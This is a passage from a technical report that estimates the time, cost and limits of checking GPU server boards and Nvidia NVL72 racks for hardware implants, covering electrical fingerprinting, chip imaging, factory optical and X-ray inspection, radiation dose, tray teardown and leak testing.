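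Electrical fingerprinting can check a board in place of X-rays, or before them. An instrument sends a weak signal into the copper planes and capacitors that supply power to the chips, and records their impedance (the ratio of voltage to current) at many frequencies. This power network resonates at frequencies that depend on its inductance L and capacitance C, according to f = 1/(2π√(LC)), and an added chip shifts them slightly. For example, using invented numbers, if an implant adds 0.1 nanofarad to a part of the network with 100 nanofarads, the resonance moves by about 0.05%. If normal capacitors vary by 10%, the same resonance differs by about 5% between genuine boards, a hundred times as much. The method therefore needs many frequencies, and works best when the board is compared with an earlier measurement of itself. Design files can replace a known-good unit, as in *Parasitic Circus*,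 but then the comparison includes all the normal variation between boards. Harrison and colleagues add that temperature and other conditions also shift the readings. The method could quickly pick out boards for X-ray, but it could not show what had changed.

### Looking inside the chips

None of these methods would find a change within a chip's own circuits. All About Circuits reported a 2023 study in which one team made small changes to the layouts of chips from four manufacturing generations, nominally 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers. A second team looked for the changes by comparing electron microscope images of the chips with the design files. According to Electronics For You, it found all of them in the three older generations and wrongly flagged about 500 of more than 1.5 million circuit cells. At 28 nanometers it had more trouble, because a speck of dirt could hide a whole row of cells.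 AI chips have far smaller features. An electron microscope also cannot image through a chip's package, so a laboratory has to open the chip, and Asadi lists one laser machine for doing this at $750,000. USC Viterbi's *Groundbreaking Method Detects Defective Computer Chips* (2019) describes an X-ray method, developed by researchers in Switzerland and at the University of Southern California, that leaves the chip intact. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, has funded faster chip imaging through a program called RAVEN. For now, imaging the inside of chips suits a few samples from a production run, and only for a buyer who can get the chip designer's files.

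## Factory X-ray and camera inspection of server boards

Factory machines inspect circuit boards with cameras and X-rays in minutes, while a laboratory CT scan of one server board takes about 14 hours or more. A large GPU board probably needs about two minutes in a camera machine, 3 to 18 minutes in an X-ray machine, and 5 to 10 minutes of human review. But factories use these machines to find soldering faults before attaching heat sinks, so a board with an implant can pass.

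### How the camera machines work

An automated optical inspection (AOI) machine usually stands right after the oven that melts the solder. It photographs the board, and software takes measurements of each part or solder joint, such as how far a part has shifted or turned. Pfab and Rothering (2025) explain in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* that a test engineer chooses these measurements and their acceptable ranges beforehand. If a value falls outside its range, the board goes to a manual inspection station, where an operator decides whether the fault is real.

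The camera covers only a small area at a time, called its field of view. The *V510i 4.0*, made by the Malaysian company ViTrox, has a field of view of 60 by 45 mm and covers 45 to 60 cm² a second, so each view takes about half a second. Projectors cast striped patterns onto the board from four directions, and software calculates each part's height from how the stripes shift. The Japanese maker Omron lists a slightly higher top speed, 67 cm² a second, in its brochure *PCB Inspection System VT-S1080-V3/S1040-V3/Z600-V3*. These are makers' figures, presumably for good conditions.

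### How the X-ray machines work

Large chips connect to the board through a grid of solder balls on their underside (a ball grid array, or BGA). Cameras cannot see these joints, but automated X-ray inspection (AXI) can. *Development of super high-speed CT X-ray automatic inspection system*, by the Omron engineer Shichiro, compares three methods: 2D radiographs, CT, and tomosynthesis, which takes several pictures over a limited range of angles and computes layers from them. Tomosynthesis is faster than CT, but its layers can be blurrier. CT usually gives the board the highest radiation dose. Nordson MATRIX sells its X-series machines in several versions, from plain 2D to 3D reconstruction.

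Omron's newer CT machines hold the board flat and still while the X-ray source and the detector circle on opposite sides of it. The beam crosses the board at a slant, so it does not pass through the board's full width as it does in a laboratory scanner. One full circle captures one field of view. Sensors measure how much the board has warped so that the software can find the right layer and then check the shape of each solder joint.

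Inspecting one joint usually requires images of several layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Based Defect Detection for Solder Joints*, collected production images of 518,292 joints that an AXI machine had flagged, and about 90% of the joints had images of four layers. The machine also draws a box around each joint, and the software examines the area inside it. Some boxes in this data were too small or in the wrong place.

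If an attacker adds a part between two of these boxes, the software may never examine it, even though the part is in the X-ray image. Omron's *VT-X750*, a catalogue for its X-ray machines, does list foreign objects among the optional checks, but it doesn't give a smallest detectable size or a detection rate.

The machines spend most of their time moving and taking exposures. According to Shichiro, Omron's older model stopped for every picture and needed 7.7 seconds per view, while its 2017 successor takes pictures without stopping and needs 3.2 seconds. On one customer's car-electronics board, total inspection time fell from about 70 seconds to 35, within the production line's limit of 37. Shichiro reports in *High-speed Inspection Technology by Continuous Movement between Fields of View* that a later version also keeps moving from one view to the next and is 1.5 times as fast as the 2017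 model. Customers now commonly ask for 30 seconds or less on a board of about 20 by 20 cm. Omron's catalogue lists around 20 seconds for both sides of a board about that size, excluding loading.

### Estimating the time for one GPU board

No maker seems to have published an inspection time for a large GPU board, so any estimate has to start from smaller boards. If Omron's 35-second board measured 20 by 20 cm, the machine probably took about ten views of 40 cm² each, at 3.5 seconds per view including movement. A board of 50 by 60 cm, an assumed size for one that carries several GPUs, has an area of 3,000 cm² and would need about 75 views. One CT pass covers both sides of the board, while AOI needs a pass for each.

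| Inspection of a 50 by 60 cm board | Views | Seconds per view | Minutes per board |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOI of both sides, at ViTrox's speed | 240 | 0.45–0.6 | about 2 |
| AXI at the speed of Omron's 2017 machine | 75 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| AXI at the speed in Omron's later catalogue | 75 | 2 | 2.5 |
| AXI with pixels half as wide | 300 | 2–3.5 | 10–17.5 |

As in laboratory CT, halving the pixel width quadruples the scan time, and it is necessary only when looking for small changes to joints or traces. GPU boards also tend to have more copper than car electronics, so each view may need a longer exposure. Ten minutes per board is a reasonable planning figure, though there is no published measurement to check it against.

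At ten minutes each, 1,000 boards take 167 station-hours, or less than nine days on one machine running 20 productive hours a day. Loading adds little time. The German manufacturer Viscom gives a handling time of up to 4 seconds for its *3D inspection system X7056-II*, which combines AXI with AOI, although a heavy GPU board may take longer.

Someone also has to write an inspection program for each board design. ViTrox estimates in the specifications for its large X-ray machine, the *V810Ai S2 XLW*, that this takes 4 hours to 1.5 days. The estimate assumes the programmer starts from the board's design files, which a buyer normally lacks.

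### Floor space, prices and staff

AXI machines for large boards are heavy because they need rigid frames and lead shielding. The table gives manufacturers' figures for three of them. The middle row comes from ViTrox's *V810i S2 Series*.

| Machine | Largest board | Room above the board | Floor space | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omron VT-X750-XL | 120 × 66 cm | 40 mm | 2.2 × 2.5 m | 5.4 tonnes |
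| ViTrox V810i S2 XLT | 97 × 66 cm | 13–50 mm | 2.2 × 2.5 m | 6.5 tonnes |
| ViTrox V810Ai S2 XLW | 132 × 132 cm | 14–50 mm | 3.3 × 3.3 m | 11 tonnes |

ViTrox's AOI machine is much smaller, at 1.4 by 1.5 m and 1.35 tonnes. Shichiro mentions that an older Omron X-ray machine weighed more than 5 tonnes and had to be moved into a customer's plant with special equipment, so a buyer could not easily set one up in a half-built data center.

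The room above the board shrinks as the pixels get finer. On ViTrox's largest machine it is 50 mm with 19-micrometer pixels and only 14 mm with 11-micrometer pixels. This follows from the way an X-ray image gets its magnification:

magnification = distance from source to detector ÷ distance from source to board

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the detector has pixels 100 micrometers wide and sits 40 cm from the source. With the board 8 cm from the source, the magnification is 5 and each pixel covers 20 micrometers of the board. To reach 10 micrometers, the machine must bring the board within 4 cm of the source, where a tall part would be in the way.

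Manufacturers' specifications don't list prices. A rough guess for planning is $500,000 for a large 3D X-ray machine and $150,000 for an automated optical inspection (AOI) machine, and either could be wrong by a factor of two. If a buyer used a $500,000 X-ray machine for only 1,000 boards and then discarded it, the equipment would cost $500 per board.

The makers do not give the number of operators either. Production lines load boards automatically, so most of the labor is likely to be reviewing false alarms. If each board takes 10 minutes of machine time and 5 to 10 minutes of review, each X-ray machine would need up to one reviewer per shift. The machines would also need a technician to write programs and clear faults, though one technician could probably look after several machines. A buyer working outside a factory would also need people to unpack, load and repack the boards.

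### False alarms

ViTrox gives a false-alarm rate of 500 to 1,000 per million, presumably per solder joint. A single large BGA chip can have 2,000 to 3,000 solder balls, so 20,000 joints is a plausible guess for a GPU board. At that rate, each board would produce 10 to 20 false alarms. Reviewing them would take 5 to 10 minutes if each took half a minute, which is also a guess.

Independent data suggest that most of the review time goes to good joints. In the production data that Pfab and Rothering used, about 99% of the joints flagged by the AOI machine were fine. Zhang and colleagues found that only about 15% of the joints flagged by their AXI machine were defective. Both datasets contain only flagged joints, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate per board or to estimate how many faults the machines missed.

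Factories tolerate false alarms because a faulty board that gets through costs more than a needless check. Their review process is better suited to catching defects than to finding implants. On a line described in *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* (2023), one operator looks at each joint flagged by the AOI machine, and a second uses a microscope to examine only the joints the first judged bad. The second operator can correct the first one's false alarms but never sees a joint the first one passed by mistake.

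Mistakes of that kind are common. *DVQI* (2023), a paper on an inspection system from the company DarwinAI, cites a Sandia National Laboratories study in which human inspectors missed 20% to 30% of defects across several kinds of inspection. If a reviewer misses 25% of the implants that a machine flags, a second reviewer independently checking the same images would cut that to about 6%. This would double the review time to 10 to 20 minutes per board, which is still short compared with days of expert work. Both reviewers would have to know to look for added parts as well as bad solder.

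Software can remove some of the false alarms before a person sees them. Zhang and colleagues trained neural networks to sort the flagged joints and report that the networks cleared about two-thirds of the good ones. But when they set the threshold to catch 90% of real defects in one set of boards, the better network caught 88% in board types that were new to it. Pfab and Rothering set a stricter target of clearing at least 40% of the false alarms while missing at most 1% of real defects, which they consider realistic for a factory. They criticize earlier studies for mostly ignoring changes in production over time. In their own data, some clusters of measurements appeared only in certain periods, so a filter that works one month may not work the next.

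Filters like these are trained on ordinary solder faults. A buyer looking for tampering should be wary of them, because a filter that was never trained on images of implants could easily classify one as a false alarm.

### Radiation dose

X-rays free electrons inside a chip, and some of the charge can get stuck in its insulating layers. That can disturb data stored in flash memory or make transistors leak current. In the University of Florida tests, for example, older flash chips became slow to erase after repeated exposure. Makers of inspection machines therefore try to limit the dose, especially to memory chips.

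The safe X-ray dose depends on the chip, so a planner cannot apply one limit to every board. Omron's two papers report dose only relative to its older machines. A buyer would therefore have to ask the memory maker for a limit and the inspection company for the dose in the same units.

According to Shichiro's earlier paper, Omron puts an aluminum filter in front of the X-ray source to remove low-energy X-rays, which affect memory chips and other semiconductors. These X-rays add little to the picture because the board absorbs most of them. Together with the shorter exposure, the filter cut the dose to 23% of the older model's. The later paper puts the newest version's dose 20% below that of its immediate predecessors but only 40% below the old model's, which would leave 60% of the old dose. Applying the 20% reduction to the earlier paper's figure would leave about 18%. Both papers cite the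 same 2018 article, so the difference may come from different test conditions, and neither figure is safe to plan with.

The later paper also describes a more useful change to Omron's software, which now predicts the dose for each component instead of one dose for the whole board. An operator can protect the memory chips and still use a strong beam elsewhere. With the earlier software, customers had to assume that every chip received the whole dose, so they turned the beam down to be safe and got worse images.

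Bill Cardoso, who runs the X-ray company Creative Electron, thinks these worries are mostly unfounded. In I-Connect007's *X-Rayted Files*, he writes that normal inspection has virtually no chance of harming microelectronics and that a chip gets a far greater dose on a transcontinental flight. He gives no measurements and admits he is biased because he sells X-ray machines. Omron also sells them, but it has added filters and dose maps, so at least its customers are concerned.

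X-ray doses add up over a board's life, so a buyer who repeats the factory's scan at the same settings doubles the dose. Halving the pixel width by moving the source to half the distance makes the beam about four times as intense at the board, which would give each chip roughly four times the dose for the same exposure time. It would be sensible to try the settings on a few spare boards first and test their memory afterwards.

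### Checking every part from the placement machine's photographs

Before soldering, a pick-and-place machine places each part on the board. It photographs the underside of the part to line it up, and normally deletes the picture within milliseconds. According to *Cybord*, an I-Connect007 interview with the Israeli software company of that name, the company keeps these pictures and analyzes them for signs that a part is counterfeit.

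Cybord's visual check takes 5 to 6 milliseconds per part, according to Automotive Industries' *Cybord inline visual AI analytics identifies defective components on the fly* (2024), which relies on the company's figures. That would add at most 9 seconds to a board with 1,500 parts if the machine had to wait for each check. It probably doesn't wait, since the check happens while the machine carries the part to the board. Siemens, a Cybord partner, says the system needs no extra hardware and does not slow the line, though the factory needs a server to run the software.

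Cybord claims 99.9% accuracy in EEJournal's *Cybord Unveils AI-Powered Real-Time Interception (RTI) Solution*. If that applies to each part, a board with 1,500 parts would have one or two wrong decisions on average. Rejecting a good capacitor costs almost nothing, but a bad part on the board is more serious, and the single accuracy figure does not separate the two errors.

A newer Cybord product, ShieldScan, also uses the AOI machine's photographs of the finished board to look for added, missing or replaced parts. Cybord's technology chief, Eyal Weiss, described it in EEJournal's *AI-Based PCBA Machine Vision Solution Ensures Supply Chain Integrity*. The software learns what a board should look like from a batch of approved boards, so it does not need the parts list or the design files. One customer added a component to a board as a test, and the software flagged both the component and a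 piece of debris. The result is encouraging, but it is one example supplied by the seller, and the customer chose where to put the part.

Of the factory systems described here, ShieldScan comes closest to looking for implants, and it adds almost no time to production. Like any camera check, it would miss an implant under a chip or inside the board. The placement photographs would not show a part soldered on by hand after the board left the line. The approved batch used as a reference also comes from inside the factory, so comparing boards with it cannot reveal seeding.

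### Heat sinks, and who runs the machines

The times above apply to boards before the factory fits heat sinks and cooling plates. A complete GPU module with its heat sink may not fit into the 40 or 50 mm of clearance above the board, and the metal would weaken the beam. ViTrox says its figures for the smallest visible features assume that the beam passes through only an ordinary multi-layer board.

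Manufacturers sell X-ray machines for thicker objects. Panel Builder & Systems Integrator's *OMRON* (2026), an article supplied by Omron, claims that the company's CT machine can check joints buried under heat sinks and shields on AI server boards. It recommends high-voltage X-rays from several angles but gives no inspection times. messe.tv's *Omron high-speed AXI and precise 3D CT imaging* describes another Omron model with a stronger X-ray tube, for tall parts that ordinary AXI cannot penetrate. Saki (2024) describes a machine for power modules with heat sinks already attached, but these modules are much smaller than a GPU board. Viscom's *iX7059 Device Inspection (XL)* accepts whole devices up to 200 kg and 2 m long, so some assembled GPU servers would fit inside. It is unclear whether the images would be good enough to find a small implant.

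Tampering may also happen at the factory itself, as in the Supermicro allegation. A dishonest manager could set the inspection program to skip one area of the board or accept a wider range of measurements. Engineers routinely change these ranges, so one more change would attract little attention.

A buyer could make this harder by having its own engineers write the inspection program from the designer's files and check that the factory has not changed it. It could also send some boards to an outside laboratory. I-Connect007's *Datest Unveils Viscom iX7059 XL 3D CT AXI System* reports that Datest, which tests electronics for others, has bought a large Viscom X-ray machine. The laboratory would need the boards before the factory fits the heat sinks, and somebody would have to guard them on the way there and back. That is manageable for a sample of 50 boards, but checking every board this way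 would disrupt production.

Buyers could also ask the factory to store every AOI and X-ray image under the board's serial number, as NSA did with its standards library in 1984. The factory already takes these images, so this would require only storage and some software. If a server later looked suspicious, a technician could remove the heat sinks, X-ray the board again and compare the new image with the stored one. The comparison would reveal a part added after the board left the line, as long as nobody at the factory had altered the stored image.

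## One Nvidia GPU rack, inspected step by step

The factory's X-ray machines are of little use once the cooling hardware is fitted, and an inspector has to work on the finished server. For Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs linked to work as one machine, photographing every tray with its cover off would take roughly 11 station-hours. X-raying the closed trays as well would bring the total to about 22. Removing the cooling plates to X-ray the bare boards would bring it to about 124. Only the tray assembly time comes from a published figure. The other times are estimates, and the totals could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

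### What is in the rack

The rack is a cabinet of flat drawers. Eighteen are compute trays, each holding two CPUs and four GPUs in the GB200 version. Nine switch trays connect the GPUs to one another over NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed link. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia announces liquid cooled GB200 NVL72 system with 72 Blackwell GPUs*, each switch tray holds two switch chips, and the rack contains about 5,000 NVLink cables totaling two miles. TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like* gives the rack's weight as 1.36 metric tons. The newer GB300 version has the same arrangement of trays.

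Many AI data centers also use an older type of server, a single box with eight GPUs on one baseboard. The figures below for this server are typical of Nvidia's H100 generation.

| | NVL72 rack (GB200) | 8-GPU server |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 | 8 |
| CPUs | 36 | 2 |
| Removable trays | 18 compute, 9 switch | usually 1 or 2 |
| Links between GPUs | about 5,000 cables | traces on the base board |
| Weight | 1,360 kg | about 130 kg |
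| Power | 120 kW | about 10 kW |
| Cooling | 45 to 126 cold plates (estimate) | 10 or more heat sinks |

A cold plate is a metal block, usually copper, with channels for liquid, clamped onto a chip to carry away heat. Supermicro's datasheet *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* confirms that the compute trays have cold plates but doesn't give the number. If one plate covers a CPU and its two GPUs, each compute tray has two, and with one more per switch tray the rack has 45. If every chip has its own plate, the rack has 126, with 108 in the compute trays and 18 in the switch trays.

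The 18 compute trays in one rack have the same design, so an inspector can use each as a reference for the others, at least when looking for interdiction.

The cables make this comparison harder. A reporter for Fast Company Middle East saw a tray of the GB200 and GB300 generation beside one from Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, and wrote that the older tray looked like a rat's nest. Cables lie a little differently in every tray, so software that compares photographs will flag many harmless differences. They also cover parts of the boards. The Vera Rubin tray has only two cables, so an extra cable or adapter would stand out.

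### Nvidia's figures for assembling a tray

An inspector who takes a tray apart has to put it back together, so the factory's assembly time is a useful starting point. Published versions of Nvidia's figures differ. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that a GB300 compute tray took about 100 minutes to assemble and that the Vera Rubin design cuts assembly and servicing time by a factor of 18. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO confirms Vera Rubin NVL72 is now in production* reports chief executive Jensen Huang's claim that "installation times" fell from two hours to five minutes. heise online reports a drop from 100 minutes to six, but for replacing an NVLink switch tray.

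Nvidia is more cautious in its own publications. In *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, it claims "up to 18x faster assembly" and significantly shorter service time, but doesn't give either time in minutes. In a post about its DGX systems, it claims only that servicing is three times as fast.

| Source | Operation | Older tray | Vera Rubin tray | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StorageReview | Assembling a compute tray | about 100 min | 5.6 min (calculated) | 18 |
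| Tom's Hardware | "Installation" | 2 hours | 5 min | 24 |
| heise online | Replacing an NVLink tray | 100 min | 6 min | 17 |
| Nvidia, Rubin overview | Assembling a tray | not given | not given | up to 18 |
| Nvidia, DGX post | Servicing | not given | not given | 3 |

The figures of two hours and five minutes are probably rounded from 100 minutes and 5.6 minutes respectively, since 100 divided by 18 is about 5.6. StorageReview's description of the operation is the most plausible, because 100 minutes is a long time just to slide a drawer into a rack.

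Even so, the five or six minutes cannot cover everything an inspector would need to redo. Workers assemble a Vera Rubin tray from finished modules, and if the cold plates are already fitted, the figure leaves out the time to fit them. None of the reports states whether the times include testing or how many people did the work. For a GB200 or GB300 tray, 100 minutes is a reasonable middle estimate for the rebuild. For a Vera Rubin tray, the threefold claim is a safer basis for an estimate than the eighteenfold one because it refers to servicing.

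### How much X-ray gets through the copper

An inspector who wants to leave the cold plates on has to send X-rays through them. The attenuation law predicts how much of the beam survives. The standard tables list each material's coefficient divided by its density, μ/ρ, so the law becomes:

I/I₀ = exp(−(μ/ρ) × ρ × x)

*X-Ray Mass Attenuation Coefficients* (Hubbell and Seltzer, 1996) covers every element up to uranium at photon energies from 1 kiloelectronvolt (keV) to 20 MeV (1 MeV is 1,000 keV). Rounded standard values for copper are 0.222 cm²/g at 150 keV and 0.059 cm²/g at 1 MeV. The Particle Data Group's *Atomic and nuclear properties of copper (Cu)* gives a density of 8.96 g/cm³. For 10 mm of copper at 150 keV, the exponent is 0.222 × 8.96 × 1 = 1.99, so exp(−1.99), or about 14%, of the photons pass through without interacting.

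Silicon's shadow also becomes fainter at higher energies. Half a millimeter of silicon removes about 1.67% of the photons at 150 keV but only 0.74% at 1 MeV. For the shadow to be five times the random fluctuation in the photon count, the detector needs (5/c)² photons per pixel, where c is the share that the silicon removes. That is about 90,000 at 150 keV and 460,000 at 1 MeV. The machine has to send that number divided by the share of photons that gets through the copper.

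| Copper | Photon energy | Share that gets through | Photons to send per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 150 keV | 14% | 0.65 million |
| 10 mm | 1 MeV | 59% | 0.78 million |
| 30 mm | 150 keV | 0.26% | 35 million |
| 30 mm | 1 MeV | 20% | 2.2 million |

Through 10 mm of copper, 1 MeV photons have no advantage over 150 keV photons, and detectors catch a smaller share of them, so 150 keV is the better choice. Through 30 mm, the machine has to send about 16 times as many photons at 150 keV as at 1 MeV. At 150 keV, an exposure that takes one second through 10 mm would take almost a minute through 30 mm.

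Most cold plates on compute trays probably contain closer to 10 mm of solid copper than 30, since they have to fit into a thin tray and are partly hollow. This is a guess, which a buyer could check by weighing one. Air-cooled 8-GPU servers instead have heat sinks made of thin fins that can be 10 cm tall, and a beam from above runs either between two fins or along the whole height of one. The radiograph then has bright and dark stripes, with almost nothing visible in the dark ones. An operator can tilt the server and take a second image to move the stripes.

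A 150 kV X-ray tube produces photons with a range of energies up to 150 keV, most of them below 75 keV. To get photons that average about 150 keV, an operator needs a tube of roughly 300 to 450 kV with a metal filter in front of it. Factory X-ray machines for circuit boards normally use tubes with much lower voltages.

The calculation also leaves out scattered X-rays. *Analysis of the Frequency and Detectability of Objects Resembling Nuclear/Radiological Threats in Commercial Cargo* (2019) uses the same law with NIST's coefficients to model a scanner for shipping containers, and ignores scattering because almost all the photons that reach the scanner's detectors come straight through. A flat detector directly behind a tray would also catch scattered photons, which would haze the image. Real exposures would therefore need to be longer than the table suggests.

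High energy also reduces the contrast between materials. At 1 MeV, a gram of nearly any material weakens the beam about equally, so the image shows little more than how much mass lies along the beam. The 1969 tables from NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, give carbon a mass attenuation coefficient of 0.064 cm²/g, close to copper's 0.059. At 150 keV, copper's coefficient is about 1.6 times carbon's, so metal stands out better from plastic and fiberglass.

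X-rays can disturb the memory chips, so the direction of the beam matters. If the beam enters through the cold plate, the copper weakens it before it reaches the chips. Imaging from the underside of the board exposes them to the full beam, which with 30 mm of copper at 150 keV means nearly 400 times as many photons for the same image.

CT scans of a closed tray would be far slower. At some angles the beam has to cross the tray's whole width, which might include 80 mm of copper. About one photon in eight million would get through at 150 keV, and about 1.5% at 1 MeV. Exponent (2026), a consultancy that sells CT services, recommends high-voltage CT for examining failed data center equipment, including cooling systems, without taking it apart, but gives no scan times. Exponent also warns that many features in such images are near the scanner's detection limit, and that telling a real fault from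 a harmless manufacturing quirk takes experience. An analyst searching for implants would face the same difficulty. CT makes sense for a closer look at one suspicious tray, but not for every tray in a rack.

### High-energy machines: price, shielding and permission

The buyer chooses between a strong X-ray tube and a linear accelerator (linac), which speeds up electrons to several MeV and fires them at a metal target to produce X-rays. The prices below are rough planning guesses that could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

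| | X-ray tube, about 450 kV | Linac, about 6 MeV |
|---|---|---|
| Practical copper thickness for finding small chips | 10 to 15 mm | 30 mm or more |
| Price with detector and shielding | $1 million | $4 million |
| Shielding | several centimeters of lead, in a cabinet or small room | concrete about 2 m thick in the direction of the beam |
| Time to set up | weeks to a few months | many months, including construction |

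About 35 cm of concrete cuts a 6 MeV beam to a tenth of its intensity. If the wall has to weaken the beam by a factor of a million, it needs six such layers, or 2.1 m. Walls outside the beam's path can be thinner because they only have to stop scattered and leaking radiation.

Higher-energy photons can also knock neutrons out of atomic nuclei. The threshold is 7.4 MeV for the most common isotope of lead and 10.8 MeV for the most common isotope of copper, according to the NIST tables. A 6 MeV linac is below both thresholds, but a 9 MeV linac produces neutrons in its own lead shielding and needs walls that stop neutrons as well as X-rays.

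In the United States, an owner generally registers X-ray machines and accelerators with the state, which sets rules for training, warning lights, door interlocks and radiation surveys. Federal rules also limit leakage from an enclosed cabinet to 0.5 milliroentgen an hour at 5 cm from its surface, which is low enough for people to work next to it. An operator could replace the linac with a cobalt-60 source, which emits photons of a little over 1 MeV, but would then need protection against theft and a license for radioactive material from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or a state that acts for it.

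A buyer with a tight schedule would do best with 450 kV tubes in shielded cabinets. The buyer could send a few trays to an outside laboratory with a linac if the copper turned out thicker than expected. A concrete bunker would take so long to build that it makes sense only for an organization that expects to inspect equipment for years.

### Three depths of inspection and their hours

**Photographs only.** Technicians pull a tray from the rack, photograph the outside, take off the cover, photograph the inside and close it again. Power, coolant and NVLink connect at the back when the tray slides in, so only the front cables need unplugging. The middle estimate is 20 minutes at the station, assuming 5 minutes for moving the tray, 4 for the cover and 11 for the photographs. Labor comes to 35 minutes, because a second person helps with the lifting and somebody spends 10 minutes reviewing the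 differences the software flags. Technicians would also need about two hours for the frame, power supplies and rear cable bundle.

Photographs would show an extra board, a device plugged in between a cable and its socket, or a chip in an open area of a board, but nothing hidden under a cold plate or cable.

**Photographs and X-rays of the closed tray.** A tray is about 45 by 80 cm, and a common flat detector is 43 by 43 cm. At twofold magnification, each image covers an area of the tray a quarter the size of the detector, so an operator needs 12 positions. Imaging each position from two angles helps to separate overlapping parts and brings the total to 24 images. At 45 seconds per image, including movement, the images take 18 minutes, and loading adds 7. The middle estimate for labor is 30 minutes, including 20 spent examining flagged differences.

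Closed-tray X-rays would probably find an implant with batteries, a transmitter or several chips, like those in the Moscow typewriters. A single tiny chip beneath a GPU is much harder to find, because the copper and the GPU's thousands of solder balls obscure it in the X-ray.

**Removing the cold plates and X-raying the boards.** Technicians take the tray apart, X-ray the boards in a factory-type automated X-ray inspection (AXI) machine and rebuild the tray. These X-rays replace those of the closed tray. The middle case for one compute tray follows.

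| Step | Station minutes | Labor minutes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove cables, hoses and cold plates | 50 | 50 | Estimate: half the assembly time |
| Clean the chips and apply new thermal material | 30 | 30 | Estimate |
| X-ray two large boards and several small ones | 30 | 40 | Estimate: 10 minutes per large board |
| Reassemble the tray | 100 | 100 | StorageReview's assembly time |
| Test for leaks | 30 | 10 | Estimate |
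| Switch on and test | 60 | 10 | Estimate |
| Total | 300 | 240 | |

The nine switch trays have fewer chips than the compute trays, and each is estimated to take half as long. They therefore count as 4.5 compute trays, which makes 22.5 for the rack. At five station-hours each, the teardown takes 112.5 station-hours, and the photographs bring the total to about 124.

The low case assumes technicians can leave many cables in place and rebuild a compute tray in 50 minutes, so the steps after the photographs take 2.5 hours. The high case assumes 10 hours for those steps, because the staff are new to the work and some steps need two people. For the 8-GPU server, the middle case allows half an hour for each GPU's heat sink, two hours for removing and refitting the large boards, 45 minutes for X-rays, an hour for tests and an hour for photographs. The low and high cases for photographs and closed-tray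 X-rays, and all the figures for the 8-GPU server, are plain estimates.

| Depth | NVL72 station-hours (low / middle / high) | NVL72 labor-hours | 8-GPU server station-hours | 8-GPU server labor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 5.5 / 11 / 22 | 8 / 18 / 40 | 0.5 / 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 / 5 |
| Photographs and closed-tray X-rays | 10 / 22 / 49 | 12 / 31 / 81 | 1 / 2 / 5 | 1.5 / 3.5 / 9 |
| Photographs, cold plates off, boards X-rayed | 62 / 124 / 247 | 53 / 108 / 265 | 4 / 9 / 20 | 4 / 9 / 24 |

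Nine of the older servers have 72 GPUs, the same number as one rack. Photographing nine servers would take about 9 station-hours, compared with 11 for the rack. X-raying their bare boards would take 81 station-hours, compared with 124 for the rack. The rack takes longer mainly because technicians have to open 27 trays and refit hoses and cables in most of them.

The deepest inspection takes 108 labor-hours for 1,360 kg, or about 0.08 labor-hours per kilogram, compared with very roughly 1.3 in NSA's search of the embassy equipment.

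Several trays can be inspected at once, so a rack does not have to take 124 hours. Six stations that shared the work evenly would finish in about 21 hours. If the trays are X-rayed closed, the X-ray machine is the bottleneck, at about 11 hours per rack. One machine with 20 productive hours a day would handle 44 racks in 25 days, so a buyer would need 12 machines to inspect 500 racks in that time. At $1 million each, the machines would cost $24,000 per rack if the buyer had no further use for them.

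The teardown would be faster for Vera Rubin trays. If removing and refitting the modules took a third of the time, as Nvidia's servicing claim implies, the middle estimate would fall from 124 to about 86 station-hours. The claimed eighteenfold speedup would lower it only to 71, because cleaning, X-rays and tests would take as long as before.

### What opening a tray costs

The leak test is slow because, in the first few minutes, a slight temperature change can affect the pressure more than a small leak does. A technician fills the tray's cooling channels with gas, closes the valves and watches whether the pressure drops. In an invented example, the gas is at 5 bar and a small leak lowers the pressure by 0.02 millibar a second. The leak causes a drop of 6 millibar in five minutes, but if the gas also cools by 1 °C, that lowers the pressure by about another 17 millibar. After 30 minutes, the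 leak accounts for 36 millibar and the temperature has had time to settle. A technician can shorten the test by using helium and a helium detector, but the equipment costs more.

A badly fitted cold plate can cause harm even if it doesn't leak. A thin layer of thermal material fills the gaps between the chip and the plate, and a technician has to replace it whenever the plate comes off. If the new layer is uneven and adds 0.01 °C per watt of thermal resistance, a GPU that gives off 1,000 watts will run 10 °C hotter. The GPU may then slow itself down, and in a training run that keeps thousands of GPUs in step, the others may have to wait for it.

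The old thermal material usually keeps an imprint of the plate, and a second imprint or a fresh patch would suggest that somebody had already removed the plate. Inspectors should photograph the material before they clean it off.

Technicians will also break some trays by bending connector pins, cracking a chip or spilling coolant. The rate is unknown, but if they damaged 1% of the compute trays they opened, about 17% of racks would have at least one broken compute tray (1 − 0.99¹⁸), and a buyer with 1,000 racks would lose about 180 trays. Exponent says replacements for large boards take weeks to arrive, so the buyer would need spare trays on site, and somebody would have to inspect those too.

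The manufacturer may refuse to repair a tray that the buyer's staff opened, so the buyer has to settle this in the purchase contract. For instance, the contract could have the manufacturer's technicians take the tray apart while the buyer's inspectors watch and run the X-ray machine. This protects the warranty, but it relies on people from the supply chain that the buyer wants to check.

Inspection also gives more people access to the inside of the hardware. An attacker who could get one technician hired at the inspection site would have an easier job than one who had to intercept a shipment. Common precautions are to have two people at every open tray, keep cameras running and put a numbered seal on each tray afterwards.

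Because of these risks, a full teardown makes sense for most buyers only on a sample of trays, or on trays flagged from photographs or X-rays. X-raying a closed tray takes a fifth as much station time as a teardown and does not disturb the cooling.

### Burn-in and acceptance tests

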